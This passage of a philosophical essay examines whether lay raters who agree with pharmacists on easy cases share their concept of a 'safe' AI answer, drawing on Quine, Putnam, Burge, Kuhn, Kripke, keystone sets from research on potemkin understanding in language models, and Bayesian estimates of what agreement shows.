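Kemp accepts the harmony but thinks it doesn't explain what two speakers have in common when they agree. He suggests replacing stimulus meaning with a "stimulus field", the physical forces and chemicals up to about a centimetre outside the body. An investigator would record each trial as a list ⟨O, L, f, v⟩, where O is the sentence, L is a place on the body, f is what is present there and v is the verdict. One of his examples is ⟨"Rotten eggs?", the nose, hydrogen sulphide, affirmative⟩. The investigator repeats this with many people and keeps the results that hold for, say, at least 95% of them. Light and airborne chemicals, unlike receptors,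 can be the same for two people, so Kemp can say that two investigators have the same or nearly the same evidence.

Other critics thought Quine's original project failed by his own standards. Ebbs, in *Quine on Observation Sentences*, argues that the 1960 account does not meet Quine's standard for replacing an unclear expression, which is that the substitute must serve the purposes that made the expression worth having. Morick (1975), in *Observation and Subjectivity in Quine*, objected that Quine had not removed subjectivity as he intended. Reports about a speaker's own mind, such as "I think I see water" or "It hurts", seem to pass Quine's test, since anyone who received the same stimulation would presumably assent to them. Banning "I" would not exclude "It hurts", and banning "it" as well would exclude "It is raining", which Quine counted as a standard example.

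Morick wrote before the later revisions, and the two-part definition largely resolves this objection. When somebody burns a hand, the people watching do not all assent to "It hurts", so the sentence does not qualify as an observation sentence, for the same reason as the nibble example.

Morick also warned of circular reasoning, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone calls "Rabbit" observational because every member of the community assents to it when a rabbit is in view, but counts as members only those who do so. Agreement is then certain whatever the sentence is. Quine's test of fluent conversation avoids this only if one can judge people's fluency without looking at their verdicts on that sentence. A company has the same problem if it screens lay raters for agreement with the pharmacist and then cites that agreement as evidence.

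### Free of theory as a whole

Quine's definition doesn't mention theory. He thought that an observation sentence was theory-free when taken as a whole, as a response to certain stimulations, and theory-laden when taken word by word. A child learns to say "Water" in the presence of water, as a response to the whole situation. At that stage the child needs no theory, and the separate words of a longer sentence such as "This is water" have no more significance than syllables. Later the child meets the word "water" in other sentences, some of which also contain "H₂O".

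He did not consider this a defect, because observation can only test a theory if the two share some vocabulary. In his example, mineralogists find an unfamiliar pink crystal, which they call litholite, and one of them has a hypothesis about its chemical composition. Together with the rest of chemistry, the hypothesis implies that litholite gives off hydrogen sulphide when heated above 180°C. The mineralogists heat some and sniff. They can recognise the smell directly, and because "hydrogen sulphide" is also a term in their theory, the result counts for or against the hypothesis.

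A visitor who knows no chemistry, like the one in Duhem's laboratory, could agree with the mineralogists that "there is a smell of rotten eggs." That sentence is observational for all of them, although only the mineralogists know that it bears on the crystal's composition.

An expert may also use theory without noticing. *Word and Object* describes someone who mixes the contents of two test tubes, sees a green tint and says "There was copper in it." The speaker once learned the chemistry behind this verdict step by step but no longer goes through most of the steps, so the verdict may feel as direct as saying that the mixture has gone green. This makes it hard to define an easy case as one that takes no specialist inference, because an experienced pharmacist might sincerely deny making an inference that a first-year student would have to write down.

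### What two people can agree on without having in common

Quine's best example of agreement without similarity involves two men, one with normal colour vision and one who cannot distinguish red from green by colour alone. Both learned the word "red" from people who approved when they used it of red things and corrected them otherwise, and both end up applying it quite accurately. The man with normal vision responds to the effect of red light on his eyes. The colour-blind man has learned to combine clues such as brightness, saturation, shape and setting, so he calls sunsets and boiled lobsters red, but not grass or uncooked lobsters.

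Quine compared speakers of a language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants. The bushes look alike from outside, but their twigs and branches fill out the shape differently. Society trains people to agree "where it matters socially" without necessarily making them alike inside. Quine had always allowed for differences in how people's nerves are wired, and in *Pursuit of Truth* he extended the comparison to differences in their sensory receptors.

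The two men are a counterexample to premise 2, because their verdicts on lobsters and sunsets match but the same feature does not explain both men's verdicts. The difference would show if they judged plain red and green patches that were equally bright, with no surrounding clues. The lay judge and the pharmacist may be in the same position. The lay judge may have learned that cautious answers with modest numbers are usually safe, much as the colour-blind man has learned that leaves are usually not red.

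Quine also compared an expert with a novice. An old American five-cent coin has an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other, and people call it either an Indian nickel or a buffalo nickel. A novice who has turned a few of them over will agree with a coin expert about every genuine one. Suppose a forger makes a coin with the usual head but something other than a buffalo on the back. Quine suggests that the novice might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while the expert might conclude that the coin is a fake. Genuine coins could not have revealed this difference, because they always have both the head and the buffalo.

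People's past verdicts don't always determine what they will say next. Someone who has seen only white swans will assent to "That's a swan" without hesitation when he sees another. But as Quine notes, the first black one may leave him undecided, to his own surprise, and he may have to settle his usage by convention. Two people who agreed about a thousand white swans could settle it in opposite ways, since more than one rule fits the white ones. A speaker who refused to call the black bird a swan might only be using the word more narrowly. The lay judge's verdict about ibuprofen, however, is mistaken, because whether the drug is likely to injure the man's kidneys doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words.

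Agreement doesn't settle what people are referring to, either. Quine points out that we could take "rabbit" to refer to everything in the universe except a rabbit, and reinterpret the rest of the language to fit. People would still assent to "There's a rabbit" in response to the same stimulations. He calls the change gratuitous and claims only that it is possible. The example is related to his thesis that translation is indeterminate, which says that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers of a language say and do, yet give different meanings for their sentences.

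Quine's view of meaning does not support the argument from easy cases, though it might seem to. He held that there is nothing in linguistic meaning beyond what people's behaviour reveals in observable circumstances, so inner differences between two judges should not matter if they behave alike. But the relevant behaviour includes everything they would say under every stimulation, whether or not it ever occurs. Two speakers whose dispositions matched over that whole range would share all the meaning that Quine thought an observation sentence has. The lay judge and the pharmacist match on a sample, and the sore knee shows that their dispositions differ outside it. Their agreement on the sample therefore gives even a philosopher who cares only about behaviour no reason to infer that they mean the same by "safe".

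### Whether "This answer is safe" is an observation sentence

Suppose a researcher shows people a medical question with an AI system's answer and asks "Safe?" Their verdicts depend on which answer they see, so "This answer is safe" is an occasion sentence. Whether it is also an observation sentence depends on the community.

Pharmacists would probably agree at once about many answers, including the one about the sore knee. But people must be able to judge an observation sentence without further investigation, and some pharmacists would look up an unusual combination of drugs in a reference book. The sentence is therefore fairly observational for them, but not completely, which fits Quine's 1960 account, where being observational is a matter of degree. According to Kemp, Quine had made it all or nothing by 1992, returned to degrees in 1993 and went back to all or nothing in 1996.

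Lay people might agree with one another more than the pharmacists do because they see less to check. They would not, for example, look anything up in a reference book after reading the ibuprofen answer. By Quine's measure, the sentence could then be more observational for lay people than for experts. This would be the same weakness in the measure that the rabbit-fly example revealed, except that here the lay people share a gap in their knowledge. A company that treated agreement among lay raters as a sign of quality would rate them highly because of that gap.

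The sentence is observational for each group but not for the two together, just as the nibble was observational for each angler but not for the group. Suppose, for simplicity, that ten lay people and ten pharmacists each judge the same 100 answers, and that all twenty agree on 80 of them. On the other 20, every lay person says "safe" and every pharmacist says "not safe". Any two lay people agree on all 100 answers, and so do any two pharmacists, but a lay person and a pharmacist agree on only 80.

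Quine's definition of an observation sentence covers every occasion on which someone might ask about the sentence, so the 80 answers on which everyone agrees are not enough to make it observational. Otherwise, even "Bachelor" would be observational whenever a researcher asked people only about men they all knew to be unmarried.

Using the widest community doesn't solve this problem, although Quine thought it gave an absolute standard. Pharmacists make up far less than 5% of the population, so if almost all lay people accepted the ibuprofen answer, a sample of the whole population could reach Kemp's 95% even if every pharmacist in it dissented. Quine's phrase "or most" creates the same problem. He meant it to allow for people whose senses don't work in the usual way, but it would also let a researcher ignore people who know more than the rest. The absolute standard identifies what nearly everyone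 would say on the spot, which may be wrong.

Quine also made stimulus meaning relative to a maximum length of stimulation, which he called the modulus. If the modulus is a minute, the lay judge and the pharmacist receive much the same stimulation when they read the ibuprofen answer, but they respond differently because she brings her expertise to it. If the modulus is long enough to include her years of training, that expertise counts as part of the stimulation. The two have then received different stimulations, and their different responses no longer count against the sentence being observational. Quine noticed this with "Bachelor", which becomes more observational if the stimulation includes the time people have spent getting to know their friends.

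Some other sentences about the answers are observational for both judges on any reasonable choice. Both can confirm on the spot that an answer recommends twenty tablets at once, or that the man with the sore knee says he takes ramipril. A judge needs collateral information to get from either sentence to "not safe". The toothache is the easier case because more people have the information it requires.

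## Three meanings of sharing a concept

According to premise 3, judges who respond to the same features share a concept, and according to premise 4, judges who share a concept will agree on hard cases. Whether either premise is true depends on what it means to share a concept.

Two people might share a concept when it has the same extension for both, meaning that it applies to exactly the same things, including things neither will ever come across. They might share it when they use the same criterion, so that the same features lead both to their verdicts. Or a layperson might share an expert's concept by deference. He intends the word to mean what experts mean by it, so it applies to whatever their word applies to, even if he could not pick those things out himself.

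### Same extension and same criterion

Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) discusses a standard example of two phrases that differ in meaning but have the same extension, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". The example assumes that every creature with one of these organs also has the other. If one zoologist sorts animals by looking for a heart and another by looking for a kidney, they will never disagree, so even complete agreement would not show that they use the same criterion. Using the same criterion does guarantee agreement, provided neither person makes a mistake.

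The simplest proposal is that a person's own verdicts determine what his concept applies to, so the lay judge's "safe" applies to whatever answers he would mark safe. On this view, the sore knee shows that he and the pharmacist have different concepts. Their agreement on headaches and toothaches could not have shown that they shared one, because a concept also applies to answers they have not yet seen, and their past verdicts don't settle which ones. Similarly, in Saul Kripke's example, the past answers of someone who has only ever added small numbers leave larger sums open.

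Few everyday words have exact extensions. Putnam notes that many things are neither clearly trees nor clearly not trees. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites the linguist William Labov's finding that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and disagree more about atypical examples than typical ones. By a strict standard, then, two ordinary English speakers may not share the concept of a cup. A looser standard could require agreement only on cases that aren't borderline, but this would not help the lay judge, because the ibuprofen answer is dangerous and not a borderline case.

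By the criterion standard, the lay judge and the pharmacist do not share a concept even when they agree about the headache, because they rely on different features. But two pharmacists might also not meet this standard if one rejects the ibuprofen because she remembers how the drugs act on the kidneys and the other rejects it because a reference book lists the combination. It would be odd to say that they have different concepts of safety.

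### Elms and beeches

Putnam argued that what a speaker has in mind does not fix what his words apply to. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. He knew little more about elms than that they are common deciduous trees. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms and not beeches, just as a forester would be. So a difference in his concepts could not explain why the two words applied to different trees.

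Putnam used an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, to argue that "elm" and "beech" could differ in meaning for him without a hidden difference in his mind. Twin Earth is like Earth, except that people there use "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms. A person there could be a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Putnam, with the same thoughts and sensations, and still mean beeches when he said "elm".

Putnam's explanation was that speakers divide the work of using a language. People who want gold wedding rings all need the word "gold", but only a few people need to be able to test the metal, and the others can rely on them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, and he conjectured that every linguistic community has some words whose criteria only some of its speakers know. He compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can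 use alone. He thought that other words, such as "chair", do not work this way, and that "water" did not before the rise of chemistry.

### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point from words to thoughts. His argument has three steps.

A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He correctly thinks that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also comes to think it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor. The doctor says this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

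Burge then asks us to imagine the same man, with the same body, experiences and history up to the time of his visit, in a community that uses "arthritis" more widely. Doctors and dictionaries there also apply the word to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

Burge argues that in that community the man has no beliefs about arthritis, because neither "arthritis" nor any other word he knows means arthritis there. His beliefs therefore differ between the two cases, although nothing about him taken in isolation does. According to *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Putnam's slogan that meanings are not in the head wrongly suggests that only the outside world distinguishes a man from his twin, whereas on Burge's view their thoughts differ too.

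The man whose doctor corrects him has a false belief about arthritis, and he must have the concept of arthritis to have that belief. He shares the concept with his doctor but misapplies it. The lay judge may be in the same position. If somebody explains to him why the ibuprofen was dangerous and he says "Then I got it wrong", he is treating the pharmacist's verdict as a correction of his own, as the patient treated his doctor's. By the deference standard, he already shared the pharmacist's concept when he marked the answer safe.

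McKinsey argues in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* that Burge's argument comes nowhere near showing what its proponents claim. Someone who thinks that concepts depend only on the individual can say that the patient had a private concept that covered thighs, so what he told the doctor was true, but then it is hard to see why he took it back. A critic can also say that the patient had a false medical belief and did not misunderstand a definition.

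Little of this affects the lay judge, who is plainly mistaken about a fact. Ramipril is not part of any dictionary definition of "safe", and people who disagree about a fact normally share the concepts they use to state it.

How far people defer to experts also varies from word to word. Marti and colleagues cite an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the word's ordinary meaning, not its botanical one. "Safe" is a mixed case. The lay judge has good reason to defer to the pharmacist on how likely the ibuprofen is to damage the man's kidneys, but he need not defer to her on how much risk is worth taking to relieve a sore knee.

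### Concept and conception

The obvious objection to the deference standard is that it makes concepts too easy to have. If a man who cannot tell elms from beeches has the forester's concept of an elm, knowing that he has it barely helps us predict which trees he will call elms.

Suppose he and the forester look at 80 pines, 10 elms and 10 beeches. He knows that elms lose their leaves in winter and pines do not, so he correctly says that none of the pines is an elm. For the other 20 trees he tosses a coin, and on average he gets 10 right. He therefore agrees with the forester on about 90% of the trees, and by the deference standard he shares her concept, but he does no better than chance on the trees where he has to tell elms from beeches.

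Defenders of deference can reply by distinguishing a concept from a conception. The concept determines what a person's thoughts are about, while the conception is what the person believes about it. Burge's patient has the same concept of arthritis as his doctor but a different conception, because he believes the disease can occur in the thigh. The distinction explains how the two can disagree. If each had his own concept, they would be talking about different things, and the patient's "It's in my thigh" would not contradict the doctor's "It can't be".

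This is a good reply on behalf of Putnam and Burge, who were not trying to predict verdicts. But it doesn't support premise 4, because verdicts depend on conceptions, and sharing a concept cannot guarantee agreement if it is what makes disagreement possible.

The reply also limits what easy cases can show. Putnam says that every speaker today must be able to recognise water reliably under normal conditions, so a person who kept getting easy cases wrong might not have acquired the word. The lay judge's verdicts on the headache and the toothache are reasonable evidence that he understands the question on the form. A forester could get similar evidence about the man who is ignorant of elms by showing him pines.

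### Kuhn on criteria and categories

Thomas Kuhn came to the question from the history of science. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (Kuhn 1983), he recalls that he and Paul Feyerabend had argued twenty years earlier that words such as "force" and "mass" often change meaning when scientists adopt a new theory. As a result, they argued, the vocabulary of one theory cannot define all the terms of the other. They called such theories incommensurable. In later papers Kuhn limited the claim to small groups of related words and worked out what people must have in common to use those words with one another.

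Two people can pick out the same things without having the same criteria. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn compares two speakers to people with different maps of the United States. The maps may use different coordinate systems and so give different numbers for Chicago, but both people will find the same city as long as the maps preserve the relative distances between places.

Kuhn's main example is the word "mass" in Newton's physics. Some students might learn it from Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. They apply a known force F to a body, measure its acceleration a, and take its mass to be F/a. They later discover by observation the law of gravity, that two bodies attract each other in proportion to the product of their masses. Other students might learn "mass" from the law of gravity and discover the second law by experiment. Kuhn admits that real students usually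 learn by a mixture of routes. But if each group learned by only one route, both would still apply "mass" to the same things and accept the same laws, and ordinary scientific conversation would not reveal the difference.

Now suppose astronomers find the moon departing from its predicted path. Students who learned "mass" from the second law could consider changing the law of gravity, but they would have to keep the second law because it is built into the meaning they learned. Students who started from gravity could change the second law but would have to keep the law of gravity. Both groups are trained physicists, and they divide on this hard case although they agree on every easy one.

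On Kuhn's view, people must share the structure of their categories. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, says that members of a community have "mutually congruent" vocabularies, which need not be identical. He was concerned mainly with words for kinds of thing, such as "dog" and "gold", and held that two such words can both apply to the same thing only if one kind includes the other. For example, a dog is also an animal, but it cannot also be a cat.

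Two communities' categories fail to match when a kind in one partly overlaps a kind in the other. Ptolemaic astronomers counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the earth, while Copernicus counted the earth but not the sun or the moon. Both sides called Mars a planet, so their kinds overlapped, although neither contained the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* calls this cross-classification, which makes translation fail for the words involved. A follower of Ptolemy could not add the Copernican "planet" to his vocabulary alongside his own.

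Kuhn used the same idea against Putnam, who had claimed that "water" applied to H₂O in 1750 just as it did in 1950. Kuhn replied that to a chemist of 1750, water was essentially a liquid, and the main divisions between substances were roughly those between solids, liquids and gases. H₂O also includes ice and steam. Chemists reorganised their categories only in the 1780s, so that one substance could exist in all three states. A chemist from 1750 and a modern one would agree that a lake or a glass of water contains water, but this would not reveal that they classified substances differently.

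A mismatch between the lay judge and the pharmacist would also have to show up as a difference in how they group answers. Suppose another answer tells a woman to take all eight of the small steroid tablets her doctor has prescribed as her daily dose after an asthma attack. The lay judge might mark it not safe because eight tablets at once sounds like too many, while the pharmacist recognises an ordinary dose and marks it safe. Both would then count the paracetamol answer as safe, but the lay judge would also include the ibuprofen answer, and the pharmacist would include the steroid answer instead.

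This looks like the two kinds of planet, but the lay judge may only lack some facts. One can find out by telling him how the drugs work. If he then groups the answers as the pharmacist does, his categories matched hers and his beliefs were at fault. A real difference in categories would remain after he learned the facts. Kuhn says that when people's vocabularies differ in structure, the same sentence can make a different statement for each, and strong evidence for one statement need not be evidence for the other. A lay judge whose categories differed in this way would hear that the ibuprofen could damage the man's kidneys and not see what that had to do with whether the answer was "safe".

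### Differences that people do not notice

Marti and colleagues tried to measure how much people's concepts vary. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about ten animals and the other half about ten American politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" The researchers asked every question twice. Each time, they also asked the participant to guess how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

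People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so they were not answering at random. The researchers then estimated how many distinct patterns of answers there were for each word. Putting everyone in a single group is simple but predicts their answers poorly, while giving each person a separate group fits the answers perfectly but is as complicated as the data. The researchers used a statistical model that balances simplicity against fit. Before it takes any answers into account, it gives a particular division of n people into k groups of sizes x₁, …, x_k the probability

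(x₁ − 1)! × … × (x_k − 1)! / n!

For three people, the model starts with a probability of 1/3 that all three belong to one group, 1/6 for each of the three ways of separating one person from the other two, and 1/6 that each person is in a separate group. It then raises the probability of divisions in which the members of each group answer alike, after allowing for how inconsistently people answered repeated questions.

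The researchers found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was about 14% to 70% for animals, depending on the word, and 13% to 33% for politicians. Participants seemed unaware of how much they differed. On most questions they expected about two thirds of people to agree with them, whatever the true figure was, and they expected to be in the majority even when almost nobody gave the same answer.

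The paper also reports average agreement between two random people of 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words. These figures cannot be plain rates of agreement, because two random members of a large group will agree on a question with two possible answers at least half the time, however the group divides. The grouping is better evidence of variation than these figures.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people each said whether 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians. Their answers fell into 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about seals.

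Neither experiment asked people which animals were finches or seals. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call all the same birds finches. The results are evidence of different conceptions, and probably of different associations, but not of different extensions, so Putnam and Burge could accept all of these results. The finding that people misjudge how much others agree with them is more useful for the argument from easy cases, because it means a lay judge's impression that he and the pharmacist mean the same thing is poor evidence that they do.

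People also seem to overestimate how much of a word's meaning they know. Jonathan Kominsky and Frank Keil (2014) reported in *Overestimation of Knowledge About Word Meanings* that adults and children do this because they underestimate how much they rely on outside sources to settle exactly what a word refers to. The effect was stronger in young children. We would expect this if people defer to experts without noticing, and it suggests that a lay judge may not know when he has reached the limit of his own understanding of "safe".

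### The dilemma for premises 3 and 4

If sharing a concept means deferring to the experts who have it, the lay judge very probably shares the pharmacist's concept of a safe answer, but he could still be wrong about every hard case. If it means having the same criterion or the same extension, people who share a concept will also agree on hard cases, apart from slips. But agreement on headaches and toothaches does not show that the lay judge and the pharmacist share one. Kuhn's account does not avoid the problem, because his two groups of physicists have matching categories and still disagree about the moon.

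Premise 4 allows the lay judge practice and help, and his deference makes him willing to accept corrections, but it does not determine what he learns from them. He will accept the pharmacist's correction about the ibuprofen and get that answer right if he sees it again. But suppose the next answer recommends naproxen, a related painkiller, to a woman of forty who has weak kidneys and takes the same two drugs as the man with the sore knee. The lay judge will mark this answer safe if he learned from the correction that ibuprofen is bad for old people, but he will reject it if he learned that painkillers of this family can harm the kidneys in combination with those drugs.

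## How many rules fit the same easy cases

The lay judge can draw at least two rules from the pharmacist's correction about ibuprofen, and they give opposite verdicts on the naproxen. Rules that fit any finite number of verdicts can likewise disagree about the next case. Suppose an AI system can give 100 different answers about medication, and a judge's rule is a list of the answers he would mark safe. If the lay judge has agreed with the pharmacist about 20 of them, 2⁸⁰ lists (about 1.2 × 10²⁴) still fit those 20 verdicts, and only one of them matches the pharmacist's list on all 100 answers.

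Most of the lists are absurd, and nobody would expect a person to hold them. But the 20 agreements do not exclude them, so anyone who infers a shared rule from those agreements needs some other reason to reject the rival lists.

### Plus, quus and grue

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has added many pairs of numbers, all of them smaller than 57. He now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that what he meant by "plus" in the past was a different function, "quus":

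x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the man's past answers fit quus as well as plus, but 68 quus 57 is 5. The sceptic asks why the man shouldn't answer 5 if he wants to use the word as he always has.

The man might reply that he learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together. The sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, because the man has only ever counted heaps below a certain size. The man might also say that he was always disposed to answer 125. The sceptic will reply that this shows what he would have answered, not what he should have answered, since people are also disposed to make mistakes. The sceptic concludes that no fact about the man makes it true that he meant plus.

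Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, but someone who generalises with "grue" will expect emeralds first examined after t to be blue. We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since a speaker who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, green otherwise) would have to mention a time to define "green". Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it far more often in predictions.

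A researcher who compares two judges can assume that each has a definite rule, contrary to Kripke's sceptical conclusion, and that there is a fact about what each would say about any answer. Her only problem is that she has seen a sample of their judgments, not all of them. She could find out whether someone computes plus or quus by asking for the sum of 68 and 57, but not by asking a million questions about numbers below 57.

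Quus is also far-fetched, whereas a careful person without medical training could easily end up with the lay judge's rule, so we can't dismiss that rule as a philosopher's invention.

### When a few cases are enough

Examiners often conclude from a handful of answers that a student understands something. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, worked out when they are entitled to. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct, and F is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set is a minimal set S of items from X such that

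if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

So anyone who gets every item in S right has the correct interpretation, and dropping any item would lose this guarantee. For example, a student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong, so a single haiku would expose the mistake.

In the 1990s the computer scientists Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied almost the same idea from the teacher's side. A teaching set for a concept, relative to a class of possible concepts, is a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. The teacher gives the labels and the examiner asks for them, but the same items serve both purposes. The teaching dimension of a class is the number of examples that the teacher needs for the hardest concept in it:

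TD(C) = the maximum, over all concepts c in C, of the size of the smallest teaching set for c.

The number of examples needed to identify a rule depends heavily on which rules are possible. If every possible rule has the form "safe up to a certain dose", two examples are enough: the highest safe dose and the next one up. But suppose a judge gets at most one of 100 questions wrong, and it could be any of them. To establish that he makes no mistakes, an examiner has to ask all 100, because any question she skips could be the one he gets wrong.

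The medication example falls between these extremes. The table gives the pharmacist's verdicts on five cautiously worded answers, along with the verdicts that follow from three rules a lay judge might hold. The last answer, which is new, recommends an ordinary dose of paracetamol to a 40-year-old woman who has weak kidneys and takes no other drugs.

| Rule | Headache, paracetamol | Toothache, twenty tablets | Sore knee, ibuprofen | Woman of forty, naproxen | Woman of forty, paracetamol |
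|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist's | safe | not safe | not safe | not safe | safe |
| Safe if the tone is cautious and no dose looks alarming | safe | not safe | safe | safe | safe |
| The same, but never safe for anyone over seventy | safe | not safe | not safe | safe | safe |
| The same, but never safe for anyone with weak kidneys | safe | not safe | not safe | not safe | not safe |

The headache and toothache items exclude none of the lay rules. The sore knee item excludes the first rule, and the naproxen item excludes the first two. The last answer excludes the rule about kidneys, so it and the naproxen item together form a keystone set for these four rules. If the lay judge might hold a rule outside these four, the company may need another item.

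The condition for the argument from easy cases follows from the definition. Let E be the set of easy cases, g the expert's rule, and H the set of rules that a lay judge might hold, including g. If the two judges agree on everything in E, the rules that he might still hold are

V = {h in H : h(x) = g(x) for every x in E}.

For agreement on easy cases to show that a lay judge and an expert use the same rule, those cases must rule out every other rule the lay judge might be using. If even one of those other rules differs from the expert's only on hard cases, no number of easy cases will rule it out.

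Claiming that the easy cases include a keystone set therefore amounts to claiming that any lay judge who agrees with the expert on all the easy cases would also agree with her on the hard ones. The argument from easy cases was supposed to establish this, so its defender cannot assume it. He needs independent evidence about which rules lay people hold.

Two judges who meet the condition give the same verdict on every case but may use different criteria, because the definition treats a rule as only a list of verdicts. The zoologist who looks for hearts and the one who looks for kidneys would meet the condition.

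### Judges who know the definition and misapply it

Mancoridis and colleagues used the framework to test language models. They reasoned that a person who can define a concept can normally also use it, so a correct definition should work as a keystone. They call it potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Potemkin story, when a model defines a concept correctly but then misapplies it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it answered correctly that they do not.

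Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to classify examples, to generate an example that met certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. They report failure rates of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale, on which guessing would score 1, and 0.55 means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. Another version of the paper gives 0.44 instead of 0.55, but the rates for the seven models average 0.55 in both versions.

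They also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then asked, in a separate query, whether that example fit the concept. After undoing the same scaling, GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32% of the time and o3-mini's less than 2%. The framework does not account for this kind of inconsistency. If a judge's verdict depends on how the question is worded, the judge has no single function f, and so no rule that another judge could share.

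The seven models in the main test date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the rates are not a guide to current systems. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also criticises the method. It argues that students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. The researchers never prove that it is, and they did not give the tasks to any people for comparison. The post's author still thinks the results are some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would make fewer errors. But the post halves the error rates for all three tasks, when the researchers had doubled only the rate for classifying, so it understates the errors on generating and editing.

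Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the first criticism. They simulated a stricter test in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass, and its performance on further questions improved only modestly. The criticism matters more than the rates for the argument from easy cases. If people can also recite a definition and misapply it, a company should not take a lay judge's correct account of "safe to follow" as proof that he can recognise a safe answer.

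Later tests on other material found related failures. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven models could solve familiar logic puzzles but rarely adjusted their reasoning when researchers altered a puzzle slightly. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers falsified definitions of technical terms and asked models to judge them. No model caught the error in 69 of these definitions. Both of the models that reason at length before answering accepted another 78 that at least one simpler model rejected. One false definition described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure must be in the primary component. The researchers suggest that models with broad knowledge fill in such gaps without flagging them. A human expert could plausibly do the same with a badly worded answer,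 while a layperson who read it literally would notice that something was missing.

### What twenty agreements are worth

A keystone set gives certainty, but a company could settle for a high probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a particular lay judge uses the pharmacist's criterion. On easy items, judges who share a criterion agree with probability 0.98, because people occasionally make mistakes. Judges with different criteria agree with probability 0.95, because the surface cue and the feature that matters nearly always go together.

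Bayes' theorem says how far n agreements should change the company's mind. If p is the probability of agreement with a shared criterion and q the probability without one, then

odds afterwards = odds before × (p/q)ⁿ.

The odds that the two judges use the same criteria start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Twenty agreements with no disagreement multiply these odds by (0.98/0.95)²⁰, or about 1.86. The new odds are 0.80, a probability of 0.44, so the judges are still more likely than not to use different criteria.

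Now suppose the company uses crossed items, on which the surface cue and the expert's criterion give opposite verdicts, as with the ibuprofen. These items are harder, so judges who share a criterion agree on each one with a probability of only 0.85. Judges with different criteria agree with a probability of 0.40, because the lay judge is sometimes more cautious than usual or makes a lucky mistake. Five agreements multiply the odds that the judges share a criterion by (0.85/0.40)⁵, or about 43, which raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.95.

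To reach 0.95 with easy items alone, the company would need about 122 agreements in a row. Judges who shared a criterion would manage that less than one time in ten, since each item carries a 2% chance of a slip. The strength of the evidence depends on how much lower the agreement rate would be if the criteria differed, so 85% agreement on crossed items can be stronger evidence of a shared criterion than 98% agreement on easy items.

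A disagreement also counts for more on the crossed items. If the judges agree on four of the five, the probability that they share a criterion is only 0.69. The formula assumes that each agreement is independent of the others, given whether the judges share a criterion. If the twenty easy items are near copies of the headache question, so that the first verdict settles the rest, they count as a single agreement, and the probability rises only from 0.30 to 0.31.

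### Why human misunderstandings may be few

A defender of the argument from easy cases can object that 0.3 is far too low a starting point. A child hears the word "dog" applied to a few dogs and soon agrees with everyone else about dogs that none of them has seen before. This would be extremely unlikely if the child were choosing among all the rules that fit the first few dogs. In a 1969 essay on natural kinds, Quine explained it by an inborn sense of similarity, which leads people to generalise with "green" and not with "grue". If people share this sense, they will tend to extend a word in the same way.

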